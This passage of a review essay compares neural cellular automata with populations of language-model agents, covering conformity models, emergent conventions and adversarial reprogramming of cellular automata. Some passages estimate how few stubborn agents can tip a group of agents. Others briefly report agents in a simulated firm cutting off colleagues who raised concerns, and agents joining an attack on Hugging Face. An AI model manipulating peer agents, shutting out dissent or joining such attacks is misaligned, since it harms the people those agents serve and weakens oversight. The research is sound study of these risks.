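which means that φ_lk = −φ_kl. Whatever strength one species gains against another, the other loses, so the contest within each cell is as strictly opposed as the contest for territory.

To keep the dishes interesting, Berdica and colleagues ran 30 side by side and scored each on how much its history differed from those of earlier dishes and how different it looked from the other 29. Every five rounds they replaced the lowest-scoring quarter with slightly altered copies of high-scoring dishes. Over 500 rounds the dishes produced spirals, gliding shapes, and clusters that shed smaller clusters that settled elsewhere.

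With seven species, practically every frame contained more than one survivor. The test was lenient, since a dish split 95% to 5% between two species would just pass. But the average dish was much more diverse, with a species entropy of about 2.3 bits out of a possible log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8, roughly what five equally sized species would produce.

The individual networks still learned only to gain territory. A second process, which discarded whole dishes when they became monotonous, seems to have sustained the variety. Berdica and colleagues also speak of emergent symbiosis, but they measured variety and coexistence, not whether any species benefited from another.

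Darlow, in *Digital Ecosystems*, took a more direct route and built the balance into the training itself. His version runs in a web browser, where users can draw walls, erase species and change more than 40 settings while the networks learn. It minimises a single number for the whole dish:

L = (1/k) log Σ_i exp( −kβ asinh(ā_i/β) ) − w · H(p)/log N

Here ā_i is the average presence of species i per cell, N is the number of species, and H(p) is the entropy of their shares. The constants are k = 8, β = 0.4 and w = 0.4. The first term falls fastest when the weakest species grows. If one species holds 5% of the grid and another holds 40%, an extra cell for the smaller one lowers this term about 16 times as much as an extra cell for the larger one. The second term rewards equal shares.

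The species also share all of their network except a final layer. Small species get a bonus in the contest for cells, and a species that has almost died out receives five new seed cells. Darlow's system therefore has a largely shared rule and a common objective, two of the features that made the original NCA cooperative.

In one run with five species, Darlow saw something that looks like cooperation. He first let the species mix, then raised the share of a cell that a species needs to survive there from 0.2 to 0.51, which led to clean borders. When he lowered it to 0.39, some neighbouring species began to interleave in checkerboard patterns along their old borders. This is partly arithmetic, since two species can both have more than 0.39 of a cell but not more than 0.51. A second run that started at 0.39 also reached interleaving after about 1,500 steps, spread over more pairs of species.

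Darlow describes the objectives as competitive with added balancing terms. He cautions that the results come from single runs without statistical tests, and that coexistence under forced reseeding doesn't show the species could coexist without it. His simulation also doesn't repeat exactly. After 94 steps, two reruns from the same saved state had different owners for about 26% of the cells, mostly at contested borders.

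Sakana AI's announcement of *Digital Ecosystems* describes learning as surprisingly stabilising: species that overextend get pushed back, and stagnant ones get nudged to grow. This is less surprising given that the loss includes a balancing term. When Darlow erased part of a wall and a species rushed through the gap, this term slowed that species until the others recovered. A researcher would have to remove the term before claiming that competing learners keep each other in check.

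Another of Darlow's comparisons may matter more for AI agents. He started six runs from the same saved state and varied only the optimiser (the procedure that turns gradients into parameter changes) and its learning rate. Under plain gradient descent, all five species settled into stable territories. With momentum, which carries earlier changes forward, and a high learning rate, one species was permanently shut out. Under Adam, a common optimiser that adapts the size of its steps, one species temporarily took over about 75% of the grid, then collapsed. The species had the same goals, networks and history in all six runs, so their training goals alone would not have been enough to predict whether they would coexist. However, with only one run per setting, some of the difference could be due to chance.

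### Selfish cells

In all of these systems, the cells of a species work for a common total. *Neuroevolution Arena* (Ge and Cheng, 2026) gives every cell its own network, with at least 12,480 weights in the main experiments. The grid has room for 10,000 cells, which collect energy, age, reproduce and die. In some versions they also learn during their lives from rewards, such as 1.5 points for reproducing and 1 point for winning a fight.

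These rewards are individual, but cells of the same type share their learning. The program averages the changes suggested by a sample of experiences and applies that average change to all living cells of that type. A cell's success therefore alters the behaviour of thousands of others.

A separate number attached to each cell, rather than the cell's own decision, determines whether it attacks or cooperates when it meets another species. Cells inherit this number with small random changes during training, but Ge and Cheng fixed it for all cells in the final tests. Two of the three test settings made all cells cooperative, and the third allowed attacks. We can use the tests to rank the cells' networks, but not to find out whether selfish cells would learn to cooperate.

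Ge and Cheng compared three ways of combining evolution and learning, each with a small and a large network, and trained every combination three times. Among the small networks, cells that learned during their lives reached average training scores of 335,000 and 299,000, against 150,000 for cells that only evolved. In direct competition, however, the small networks that only evolved won 11 of their 15 match-ups, more than any other type. Large networks that only evolved won 2 of 15. The ranking was also unstable, since only 4 of the 15 pairings of types had the same winner in all three training runs. Ge and Cheng conclude that no type is generally best. This is discouraging for someone choosing agents for a group, because a high individual training score did so little to predict how a network would do against rivals.

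Older automata with hand-written rules offer clearer examples of selfish cells. In *An exhaustive exploration of the parameter space of the Prisoners' Dilemma* (2007), each cell in a row of 1,000 cooperates or defects in a prisoner's dilemma with its neighbours, and may then copy one of them. In *Spatial patterns and scale freedom in a Prisoner's Dilemma cellular automata*, each cell also changes state according to its own total payoff. Neither model uses a common reward or training, yet cooperation can survive in clusters.

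A simplified version shows how. Two neighbouring cooperators each earn 1 from the other, a defector earns T from a cooperating neighbour, with T between 1 and 2, and all other payoffs are 0. Each cell then copies the highest earner among itself and its two neighbours. Where a long row of cooperators meets a long row of defectors, the last cooperator earns 1 and the first defector earns T. The last cooperator keeps cooperating because its cooperating neighbour earns 2, so the border holds. If cells also play against themselves, the last cooperator earns 2, which is more than T, and the first defector starts cooperating. In the 2007 paper, self-interaction also widened the range of conditions in which cooperation prevailed.

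Because cells can't move, the cooperators mostly deal with one another, and this lets them survive. AI agents that can contact anyone lack this protection unless they choose their partners, as Chassang's farms did by refusing to trade with selfish farms.

*Coralai* (2024) evolves neural rules through selection instead of training them with a loss. Its organisms are NCAs that survive, merge and mutate locally. An exploratory experiment produced competition between mobile and stationary organisms, cycles in which resources ran out and recovered, and what *Coralai* calls symbiosis.

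### A winner but no principal

If one species takes over an entire dish, its loss is as low as it can be, so by that measure training has succeeded completely. The resulting monoculture might disappoint Zhang and colleagues, who hoped for growing complexity. But it isn't misaligned in any sense, because the species wasn't acting on anyone's behalf and nobody had specified how the grid should look.

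Unlike the cells, the agents that deliver aid after an earthquake in Carichon and colleagues' example each have a principal who can check the result. Conflict between agents becomes an alignment problem because someone outside the conflict cares how it ends. In this example, the agents can fail one principal while serving another, or fail all of them by arguing until the supplies spoil.

Darlow's balancing loss does set a goal for the whole dish, but the species train directly on it, just as the lizard's cells trained directly on the lizard image. Berdica and colleagues come closer, because their species pursue territory while the designers want variety and can get it only by choosing which dishes to keep. But they score each dish as a whole, and none of its species acts for a principal of its own.

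An experiment on alignment would need at least two owners who want different things from the same grid. One might want a lizard and the other a gecko, and both would fit only if each pattern shifted slightly to the side. Each owner's species of cell would train on that owner's picture. Researchers could count how often the two species reach an arrangement both owners would accept, and how often they disrupt each other and spoil both pictures.

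## Do populations of language-model agents follow simple local rules?

Every automaton described so far started from a rule that someone had written, trained or evolved. Researchers who study language-model agents can instead put agents in a group, record what each one does in each situation, and look for a simple rule that describes the behaviour. Some of the rules they have found have far fewer parameters than the 8,000 of a growing NCA, and one rule has only two.

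### Fifty agents and two opinions

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, ran groups of 50 agents, all using the same language model. Each agent held one of two opposing opinions, such as "renewable energy" or "fossil fuels". At each step, the program picked one agent at random, showed it the current opinions of the other 49, and had it choose which opinion to support. Agents had no memory of earlier steps, including their own last answer. The program gave them new random names and shuffled the list each time, so an agent could learn little from it beyond how many others held each opinion. The prompt did not tell agents to agree with one another and offered no reward.

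If N_A agents support opinion A and N_B support opinion B, the collective opinion is

m = (N_A − N_B) / N

It is 1 when everyone supports A, −1 when everyone supports B, and 0 when the group is evenly split.

One pair of opinions was "gender self-identification" (A) and "biological sex classification" (B). Groups of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, always moved to A when they started evenly split. When 35 of the 50 agents started with B, some groups moved to A and others to B. When 45 started with B, nearly all groups stayed with B. But on energy, Gemma groups ended up supporting renewables from every starting point. The starting split also didn't determine where groups of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, ended up on the gender question.

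### A rule with two numbers

To explain these differences, De Marzo and colleagues measured how often a single agent chose A at each value of m. One formula fitted almost all of the results:

P(m) = ½ { tanh[ β(m + h) ] + 1 }

As support for A grows, tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so P rises from 0 to 1. The parameter β measures conformity. The larger it is, the more abruptly an agent switches to the majority's side, and at β = 0 the agent chooses A or B with equal probability. The parameter h measures bias toward A. An agent is undecided when m = −h, so canceling a bias of 0.1 takes 55% support for B, and canceling a bias of 0.4 takes 70%.

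The researchers fitted this formula for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, most of them political and a few harmless, such as pizza or pasta. The curve kept roughly the same shape when they changed the wording of the prompt, the randomness of the model's output, or the size of the group (from 20 to 500 agents), but they ran these checks with only two or three models. The fitted values of β and h shifted somewhat with the wording.

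### How a group gets stuck

To get from one agent to the whole group, De Marzo and colleagues used a mean-field model, in which each member responds to the average state of the group instead of to particular neighbours. This is often a crude simplification, but here every agent really did see everyone else's opinion. If we count A as 1 and B as −1, an agent's next choice is on average

P(m) − [1 − P(m)] = tanh[ β(m + h) ]

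A large group stops changing when this average equals the opinion it already has:

m = tanh[ β(m + h) ]

Physicists use the same equation for magnets, with β as the inverse of temperature and h as an outside magnetic field. (Singh also reads consensus among the cells of a ring as a spin system, which belongs to the same family of models.)

If β is 1 or less, a biased group always ends up on the side of its bias. If β is above 1 and the bias is weak, the equation has three solutions. One is a majority for A and another is a majority for B, and the group returns to either after a small disturbance. Between them lies a tipping point. As the bias toward A grows, the tipping point and the majority for B move closer together until they meet and vanish. They meet where the right-hand side of the equation has a slope of exactly 1, which means that β(1 − m²) = 1 and therefore

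|m| = √(1 − 1/β)

Putting this back into the equation gives the critical bias, above which a group can no longer get stuck:

h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) · artanh √(1 − 1/β)

For β = 2, the turning point is |m| = √0.5 ≈ 0.71. Since artanh 0.71 ≈ 0.88, the critical bias is about 0.71 − 0.44 = 0.27.

A bias of 0.1 is below this limit. If more than about 60% of agents start with B, the group settles at m ≈ −0.93, with about 48 of 50 agents supporting B, even though each would choose A 60% of the time in an evenly split group.

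A group with a bias of 0.4 can't get stuck like this. Suppose all its agents start with B, so m = −1. The right-hand side then gives −0.83. Using that as the new m gives −0.70, and further repetitions give −0.54, −0.27, 0.26, 0.87 and 0.99, so nearly all the agents have moved to A.

For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the region where a group can get stuck. The share was about 60% for a Flash version of Gemini 2.5 and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. Both were small models from 2025, and the researchers had turned their reasoning off or down to the minimum. The shares could be quite different for the models people now use for difficult work.

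To test the prediction, the researchers took 20 random opinion pairs for each of the nine models and started ten groups per pair with about 95% of the agents on the side the model disfavours. Groups inside the predicted region tended to stay there, and groups outside it tended to return to the favoured side. This is good evidence for the formula, because two numbers fitted to the choices of single agents predicted what whole groups would do.

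### Agents that never change their minds

Stubborn agents can push a group over the tipping point, and the group can stay there after they are removed. De Marzo and colleagues added stubborn agents that always supported B to a group of 50 Gemma agents, and later removed them. On the gender question, 35 stubborn agents moved the group to B, and it stayed there without them. On energy, the group went back to renewables after the stubborn agents were removed, even though there had been 225 of them.

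We can also use the mean-field equation to estimate how many stubborn agents such an attack needs, if we include them in the average that everyone sees. For β = 2 and a bias of 0.1, it takes about 14 to turn a group of 50 away from A. It takes only about 6 agents who insist on A to bring the group back, because they push in the same direction as the group's bias. In some of the cases the researchers studied, stubborn agents making up less than 10% of the group were enough to tip it.

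### When agents remember

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied agents that saw much less of the group but had some memory. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents out of 24 each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent's prompt listed its last five interactions but didn't mention that the agent belonged to a group.

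With each of the four models tested, the agents settled on one shared letter, in three cases within about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 agents agreed about as quickly. Nobody had trained the agents to do this as a group or rewarded them for group-wide agreement.

Some letters won more often than others, even in models that had shown no preference among them in the first interaction. The researchers traced this to the agents' memories by studying games with only two letters, such as M and Q. An agent almost always kept its letter after a match and switched after a mismatch. But mixed histories revealed a preference that testing a single agent without a history would have missed. An agent that had said M to a partner who said Q, and then Q to a partner who said M, chose M next with a probability of 0.85. With the letters swapped, an agent that treated them alike would choose Q with the same probability,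 but the measured probability was 0.45.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, used the same kind of game to study what happens as groups grow. Querying a language model at every meeting is expensive, so they first recorded how likely the model was to choose each word given each possible memory. With two words and up to five remembered interactions, there are (4⁶ − 1)/3 = 1,365 possible memories. They then used a table of these probabilities in place of the model in simulations of 10,000 or more agents. In the cases they checked, groups that used the actual model behaved much the same.

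They tested four models on eleven pairs of words. Interaction strengthened some initial preferences, reversed others, and created some where there had been none. For the pair "her" and "his", single agents had nearly the same tendencies across all four models, but groups of Qwen and Phi agents converged on "her", and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents converged on "his".

Larger groups were more predictable. GPT-4o groups choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 63%, 72%, 98% and 100% of runs at four increasing sizes. Above a threshold size, every run that reached agreement ended with the same word. That threshold was 2 agents for one combination of model and words and about 10,000 for another. Larger groups are more predictable partly because random variation averages out. If 24 agents each toss a fair coin, the share of heads typically differs from 50% by about 10 percentage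 points, compared with half a point for 10,000 agents.

For very large groups, they also used a mean-field model:

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

Here x_k is the share of agents with memory k, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i ends up with memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. For many combinations of model and word pair, agreement on either word is stable under this equation. A large group that starts with empty memories always settles on the same word, but a group that already agrees on the other word could keep using it, much like the stuck groups of De Marzo and colleagues.

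*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), which three members of De Marzo's team worked on, reports that groups stop coordinating above a critical size that depends on the model. In the mean-field equation, this would happen if the strength of conformity, β, fell to 1 or below as groups grew, because an unbiased group can sustain a majority only if β is above 1. But in the 2026 experiments, β mostly held steady or rose slightly in groups of up to 500 agents. Those experiments used newer models, so both results could be right.

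A committed minority of agents can also overturn a convention. Ashery and colleagues found that the number of agents needed depends on which word they are trying to replace. According to *Indirect tipping* (2026), the share of committed agents needed approaches a fixed value as the group grows. A smaller minority can sometimes succeed by first promoting an intermediate convention and then switching to the one it wants.

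### Neighbours instead of the whole group

De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, arranged language-model agents much like the cells of an NCA. Identical agents sat on a square grid with wrapped edges, in sizes up to 35 × 35. The program picked them at random, told each one whether its four neighbours were in the state "yes" or "no", and asked which state it would like to have. De Nobili then fitted

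log[ P(yes) / P(no) ] = 2(h + J · k)

where k is the number of "yes" neighbours minus the number of "no" neighbours, J is the influence of each neighbour, and h is the agent's bias.

In all three small open models that De Nobili tested, the bias influenced answers far more than the neighbours did. Llama 3.1 8B responded most to its neighbours, with J ≈ 0.35 and h ≈ 2.8 at the lowest level of randomness. Even when all four neighbours are "no", the formula gives 2 × (2.8 − 1.4) = 2.8, which is a 94% chance of "yes". The grid therefore fills up with "yes" and looks like agreement, although most agents would have said "yes" whatever their neighbours said. De Nobili concludes that such a consensus is no stronger evidence than one agent's answer.

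These agents had nothing to discuss, and De Nobili notes that changing the prompt can alter the balance dramatically. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) gave groups of 32 agents a maths problem with two possible answers, or a political statement to accept or reject. Over eight rounds, the agents exchanged short messages stating a position and one reason for it. Each agent could write only to its neighbours in a network. Some links were friendly and others unfriendly, and the program sorted the messages each agent received into a friendly inbox and an unfriendly one.

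In a slightly simplified notation, the rule they fitted is

P(agent i chooses +1) = σ( a · F_i + b · U_i + g_i )

F_i is the sum of the friendly neighbours' opinions, each +1 or −1, and U_i is the same sum for unfriendly neighbours. g_i is the agent's own leaning on the question, and σ turns the total into a probability. For GPT-4o-mini on maths problems, the weight on friendly neighbours (a) was 3.03 and the weight on unfriendly ones (b) was 0.18, so agents followed their friendly neighbours and almost ignored the unfriendly ones.

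El and colleagues fitted the rule on random networks and then tested it on other kinds, including square grids. They scored predictions so that always predicting no change would earn 50%. For GPT-4o-mini agents on a square grid with political statements, the rule scored 93% at predicting one round ahead. A mean-field model, which used only the group's average opinion, scored 65%. For predictions of all eight rounds from the starting opinions alone, the scores fell to 84% and 62%. The mean-field model is much worse here because these agents, unlike those of De Marzo and colleagues, had particular neighbours.

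### A measured rule and a trained rule

The experiments resemble NCAs in that many similar parts follow one compact rule, but the rules have different origins.

| System | What a member responds to | Memory | Source of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing NCA | the 3×3 block around it | twelve hidden numbers per cell | training on a target image |
| De Marzo and colleagues | everyone else's opinion | none | fitted to agents' choices |
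| Flint and colleagues | its past partners' words | up to five interactions | read from the model's word probabilities |
| De Nobili | four neighbours | none | fitted to agents' choices |
| El and colleagues | messages from its neighbours | latest messages only | fitted to changes of opinion |

In the experiments with language models, researchers measured the rule in the groups of agents they wanted to describe. If the formula for P(m) made bad predictions, it would be wrong about those agents. The update rule of a growing NCA can't be wrong in this way because it doesn't describe anything outside the grid. It was trained to produce a lizard, and it succeeds if a lizard appears, regardless of how language models behave.

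The mean-field model of De Marzo and colleagues also leaves out the spatial arrangement that makes an NCA interesting. It predicts a single number, m, which wouldn't change if we shuffled the 50 agents, whereas shuffling the cells of the lizard would destroy the picture. We therefore can't use this model to study whether a group of agents can divide up a task as the cells divide up a picture. De Nobili's grid does have positions, and its fitted formula amounts to a cellular automaton with a measured rule, but its agents barely respond to their neighbours.

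Neural cellular automata (NCAs) and populations of language-model agents can both have several stable states, and both can recover into the wrong one, as Stovold's geckos did when they lost their legs. But even a light switch has two stable states, so this similarity doesn't justify applying more specific results from one to the other. For example, a curve fitted to the opinions of Gemma agents gives us no reason to expect that they would repair a damaged group as a regenerating NCA repairs its picture.

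These experiments support using simple models fitted to the agents being studied, but they don't show that results from NCAs apply to those agents. To build an automaton that represents AI agents, researchers could measure how agents respond to their neighbours and base the rule on those measurements, instead of training the rule to produce an image.

### What the fitted rules leave out

In most of these experiments, agents choose between two options and have no stake in the result. An agent that supports fossil fuels loses nothing by doing so and has no principal who wanted something else. The naming game awards points, but both players always receive the same number, so each meeting is a common-payoff game. In the experiments of El and colleagues, an unfriendly link is only a label on an inbox and involves no conflict of interest. The fitted rules therefore give no evidence of how agents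 behave when they could gain by misleading each other.

Simple rules also grow quickly as agents remember more. If Flint and colleagues' agents remembered ten interactions instead of five, the table of memories would grow from 1,365 entries to about 1.4 million. A working agent may have a long record of emails and files, and it can choose whom to write to. In Shen and colleagues' simulated consultancy, agents stopped writing to those who raised concerns. That could not happen in a group where the program shows every agent all the others' opinions.

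Most of the populations were copies of one model. The main exception is a group of 64 agents, half GPT-5.6 Sol and half DeepSeek-V4-Flash, that El and colleagues tested. Their rule still scored about 80% when predicting one round ahead and about 70% when predicting all the rounds from the start. Mixing models does not seem to rule out a simple description, at least when the agents only exchange opinions.

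De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned when it settles against the choice it would make from an even start, regardless of what its principal wants. A group that prefers pizza but gets stuck on pasta is therefore misaligned, while a group that starts with a harmful preference and keeps it is not. An initial preference may also be wrong. In the experiments of El and colleagues, groups working on maths problems switched from a wrong majority to the correct answer more often than the reverse. On political statements, three of the four models drifted to the political right, and there was no answer key to settle whether this was an improvement.

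In *Agentic Microphysics*, Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) argue that a rule of this kind should reproduce a collective pattern, identify the process behind it, and agree with evidence from agents in real use. Direct measurements of agents' choices help identify the process, but these studies all used artificial groups. OpenAI's records of the July attack on Hugging Face might provide a test outside the laboratory. A researcher could check whether agents were more likely to join when they had seen more of the others take part, and whether that likelihood followed the curve that De Marzo and colleagues found.

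## When does a success or failure in the automaton tell us about agents?

Nobody fitted the rule of a growing NCA to the behaviour of agents, so anyone who draws a conclusion about agents from it has to explain why the conclusion follows.

How much researchers have to explain when they apply an automaton result to agents depends on the conclusion they draw. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, argues that we should judge a model by whether it is adequate for a particular purpose. In her view, adequacy depends on the target, the user, the method and the circumstances together. Suppose forecasters can rely on a model to predict whether a storm surge will pass a dangerous level within 48 hours. The model is adequate for that purpose, but its record doesn't help much in deciding whether to trust it with a different question.

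An NCA might be good enough to prove that something is possible but useless for predicting what an insurance firm's agents will do. Researchers might want to draw four kinds of conclusion from an NCA: that something is possible, that a problem persists even under favourable conditions, that something is impossible, or that the same process is at work in the grid and among the agents.

### What a regrown tail proves

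A regenerating NCA that repairs its lizard pattern shows that parts with only local information can restore a whole without a central controller, at least after a central procedure has trained them. Salamander regeneration had already shown that living cells can do this. The NCA result adds that a rule with about 8,000 parameters is enough and that gradient training can find it.

*Understanding (With) Toy Models* (Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann, 2016) calls this kind of result a how-possibly explanation. Its main example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which agents of two colours live on a grid and move if fewer than about 30% of their neighbours share their colour. The colours soon separate. This explains how segregation could arise among people without strong prejudices, but not how it actually arose in Chicago, where income and education may have mattered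 and people did not start out at random addresses.

Reutlinger and colleagues say that a toy model embedded in a well-confirmed theory can explain how something actually happens. For example, a model of the Earth's orbit that includes only the Earth and the Sun is false, but physicists can use Newtonian mechanics to add the other planets and calculate how much difference they make. The growing NCA has no such theory behind it, so nobody can calculate how much worse the lizard's repair would be if rival principals were added.

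Reutlinger and colleagues also require that a scientist be able to grasp the model. They contrast Schelling's grid with a simulation of unemployment in Stockholm that has 87,924 agents and draws on demographic data. The simulation is more realistic but probably too complex to grasp. An NCA is a borderline case, because its design fits on a page but its learned rule is largely opaque, as Hartl and colleagues concede. It can therefore prove that repair is possible without providing a good explanation of how repair happens.

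In one sense, AI agents can do whatever the cells can. Someone could put one agent at each site of a grid, give it a programming tool and the 8,000 weights, and have it compute its cell's next 16 numbers from its neighbours' messages. This would be slow and expensive, but the agents would regrow the lizard as the cells do. But the insurance firm needs agents that can take over a failed colleague's claims while doing their own work, and regrowing a lizard doesn't show that anyone knows how to train those.

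### Failure without conflict

A failure in the automaton can be more informative than a success. The cells share a rule and a loss, so conflicting incentives can't explain a failure. If a group fails even under these favourable conditions, one might expect a group with conflicting interests to fail too.

*Self-classifying MNIST Digits* (Randazzo, Mordvintsev and colleagues, 2020) is a good case to try this on. Its cells form the shape of a handwritten digit and have to agree on which digit it is. The images measure 28 × 28 pixels, and a cell is alive if its pixel is brighter than a low threshold. Each cell has a fixed channel for its pixel's brightness, nine channels for communication, and ten for its answer, one for each digit from 0 to 9. All cells run the same network, which has fewer than 25,000 parameters.

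The researchers sometimes swapped the digit for another partway through training, so the cells had to be able to change their answer. The loss compared every cell's answer with the correct digit. The first version used cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification.

That version was accurate but unstable. After 200 steps, 95.3% of cells on average had the right answer, but all the cells agreed in only 66.2% of digits. In the others, a few cells showed a different digit, often switching back and forth. Agreement had been higher earlier in the run.

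| Training | Cells with the right answer at step 200 | Digits with full agreement at step 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy loss | 95.3% | 66.2% |
| Squared-error loss | 94.7% | 85.2% |
| Squared-error loss with noise | 95.3% | 88.1% |

Randazzo and colleagues think the loss caused the problem. Cross-entropy keeps falling as a cell's correct output grows relative to the others, so the outputs never settle, and cells keep passing changes to each other after they have agreed. A squared-error loss is lowest when the correct channel is exactly 1 and the rest are 0, so it doesn't push the outputs to keep growing. Switching to it improved agreement by 19 percentage points, and adding a little noise to the updates added another 3.

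No cell could gain anything by refusing to agree, so this failure shows that a common goal doesn't guarantee agreement. We can learn little else about agents from it. If the researchers are right about the cause, the failure comes from how one loss function treats large numbers. Agents that exchange sentences have no such numbers to inflate, so we would need a separate reason to expect a group of them to keep switching between answers.

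The gap between the table's two columns has a counterpart in any group because it follows from arithmetic. If each of 100 cells were wrong independently 4.7% of the time, all of them would be right in only 0.953^100 ≈ 0.8% of digits. Agreement was far more common than that, so the errors must have been concentrated in certain digits. If a developer reports only how often the average agent is right, readers learn very little about how often the whole group is right.

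### One hostile cell in a hundred

In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Cellular Automata* (2021), four of the five researchers attacked this automaton. They froze its network and replaced some of its cells with foreign ones. The foreign cells ran a second network of the same design, trained to make the whole group answer "eight" whatever the digit. They couldn't change the original cells' rule and could influence those cells only by sending them signals.

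The attack was easy to train, taking about 2,000 steps, roughly a hundredth of what the original automaton had needed. The researchers trained it with 10% foreign cells, but 1% was often enough. In a digit with 100 live cells, a single cell could therefore change the answer of the other 99. When the researchers removed the foreign cells after 200 steps, most digits returned to the right answer, though some did not.

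This experiment shows how few foreign cells it takes to overturn a group with a shared rule and goal. Up to 99% of the cells shared a rule and were trained on one loss, but this did not protect them. The result is not another failure under favourable conditions, because the foreign cells have their own network and their own goal, and a best-case argument has to exclude that kind of conflict.

There are two reasons not to apply the 1% figure to agents. First, the researchers had complete knowledge of the original network, because they trained the foreign cells with gradients that passed through it. A hostile agent would often know much less about the other agents. Second, the original cells were never trained alongside foreign cells and could not learn during the attack. A group trained with hostile members might do better, but the researchers changed only the foreign cells.

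The same attack worked much less well on the growing lizard. With 10% foreign cells, attempts to remove its tail sometimes succeeded, sometimes only shortened the tail, and sometimes made the whole pattern unstable. Attempts to turn the lizard red failed completely at 10%. At 60%, they worked for a while but broke down in longer runs.

Randazzo and colleagues suggest that the digit's cells depend more on information from distant cells than the lizard's cells do, which never have to become part of a different shape. When a one becomes a seven, a cell at the bottom of the stroke still has the same pixels around it, so it can detect the change only through its neighbours.

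If this is right, designers face a trade-off, because a group that responds quickly to distant news is also easier to mislead. That seems plausible for agents too. But the two automata also differ in their tasks, filters and network sizes, so the comparison doesn't establish the cause even for cells.

### An impossibility proof and its premises

Some failures occur because cells are so limited. One example comes from the majority task, which Singh used to study mixed languages. *Two-dimensional traffic rules and the density classification problem* (2016) recounts that Land and Belew proved in 1995 that no deterministic automaton with two states per cell can solve this task perfectly on a ring. If this result applied to AI agents, no group of them could reliably take a vote.

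To prove the result by contradiction, suppose a rule classifies rings of every size correctly. It must leave a ring of only 0s or only 1s unchanged. Now suppose one step of the rule increases the number of 1s on some ring.

1. Join many copies of this ring into a longer one, and add a stretch of only 0s or only 1s so that 0s outnumber 1s by exactly one.
2. In the next step, every copy gains at least one 1. Only the few cells near the ends of the added stretch behave differently, so with enough copies, the 1s are now in the majority.
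3. The cells have no memory, so the rule has to treat this ring like any new one with a majority of 1s. It turns every cell to 1, which is wrong, because the original majority was 0.

The same argument with 0 and 1 exchanged shows that a perfect rule can never reduce the number of 1s. The rule must therefore always keep the number of 1s the same. But then it can never turn a ring with a single 0 into a ring of only 1s, so no perfect rule exists.

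The proof applies only to cells that have no memory, follow a single rule and never act at random. Researchers have relaxed each of these conditions.

*Solution of the Density Classification Problem with Two Cellular Automata Rules* (Fukś, 1997) showed that two simple rules, applied one after the other, solve the task perfectly. Under the first, each 1 moves one place to the right if that place holds a 0, like a car in traffic. After enough steps, any two neighbouring cells that match hold the majority value. Under the second rule, each cell takes the majority value among itself and its two neighbours, so these matching pairs grow until they fill the ring. For example, two steps of the traffic rule turn 1110010 into 1010101. The 1s at the two ends are neighbours on the ring, and three steps of the majority rule turn every cell to 1. The cells need a clock to switch rules at the right time.

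Giving cells a memory also helps, though it hasn't produced a perfect solution. In *Solving the Density Classification Task Using Cellular Automaton 184 with Memory*, Stone and Bull (2009) added memory to the traffic rule, which then performed nearly as well as the best known automata whose cells see three neighbours on each side. According to *Two-dimensional traffic rules and the density classification problem*, a designer who lets cells act at random can make the chance of error as small as desired, but never zero.

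AI agents can get around the proof even more easily. *Density Classification Quality of the Traffic-majority Rules* (2014) explains that the task is hard for cells partly because no cell differs from the rest in a way that would let it act as organiser. Agents can have names, remember what they have read, and write to anyone, so one of them can collect the votes, count them and announce the result. *One Dimensional nary Density Classification Using Two Cellular Automaton Rules* points out that the problem is trivial with a global counter. Agents may still miscount or lie, but the theorem doesn't cover those failures.

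The theorem doesn't cover all automata either. *Communication Heterogeneity and Collective Consensus in Neural Cellular Automata* cites it to explain why the majority task is hard, but Singh's cells each hold eight real numbers. Seven start at zero and then change, so a ring partway through a run differs from a new one, and the third step of the proof fails.

Some failures of the digit automaton have a similar cause. If a handwritten five has a detached top stroke, the cells in the two parts cannot exchange signals, and Randazzo and colleagues did not expect the smaller part to find the right answer. Agents with a shared message board would not have this problem.

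Bernstein and colleagues' proof that decentralised decisions are hard is more relevant to agents, because its premises describe them better. The proof lets each agent remember everything it has observed, and assumes only that the agents observe different things and share a reward. If they could share all their observations freely, they could plan as a single agent and the proof would no longer apply.

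### Why failures carry further than successes

We can state the general argument with two sets of conditions, C and D, where D has all the advantages of C and some more. Let S be 1 if a group succeeds under given conditions and 0 if it fails. If extra advantages never do harm, then

S(C) ≤ S(D)

If setting D has every advantage of setting C and some extra ones, a failure under D implies a failure under C. A success under D implies nothing about C, because it may have depended on any of the extra advantages. For example, suppose D is a grid of cells with a shared loss and C is the same grid with conflicting losses. If the cells fail at a task under the shared loss, they will also fail under conflicting losses, but if they succeed, it may be only because the loss is shared.

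AI agents don't fit this scheme neatly. They often lack the cells' common objective and joint training, but they have far greater abilities, so even a failure in the automaton carries over to them only if greater abilities would not have prevented it. The majority theorem doesn't meet this condition. The digit automaton's unstable answers may not either, since an agent could write down the answer and keep to it.

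An extra advantage, such as a shared rule, can also do harm. Sharing a rule helps when a cell has to replace its neighbour, but it causes the failure in Emmons and colleagues' example. Ten robots with one shared strategy could not reliably arrange for exactly one of them to act differently, while ten robots with different strategies could do it every time.

Researchers can relax some of the favourable conditions by testing automata with mixed rules or competing goals. A success under these conditions, which are closer to C, should count for more, but only with respect to the condition they relaxed. Singh's mixed training, for example, is some evidence that groups can learn to handle mismatched protocols of a kind they have practised with, but it is no evidence about conflicting goals.

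In the experiments with rival species, the cells don't all share a goal, but no species acts on behalf of a principal. No experiment with NCAs has yet combined cells that follow different rules, conflicting goals and an outcome that someone outside the grid asked for.

### Tracing the same process in both systems

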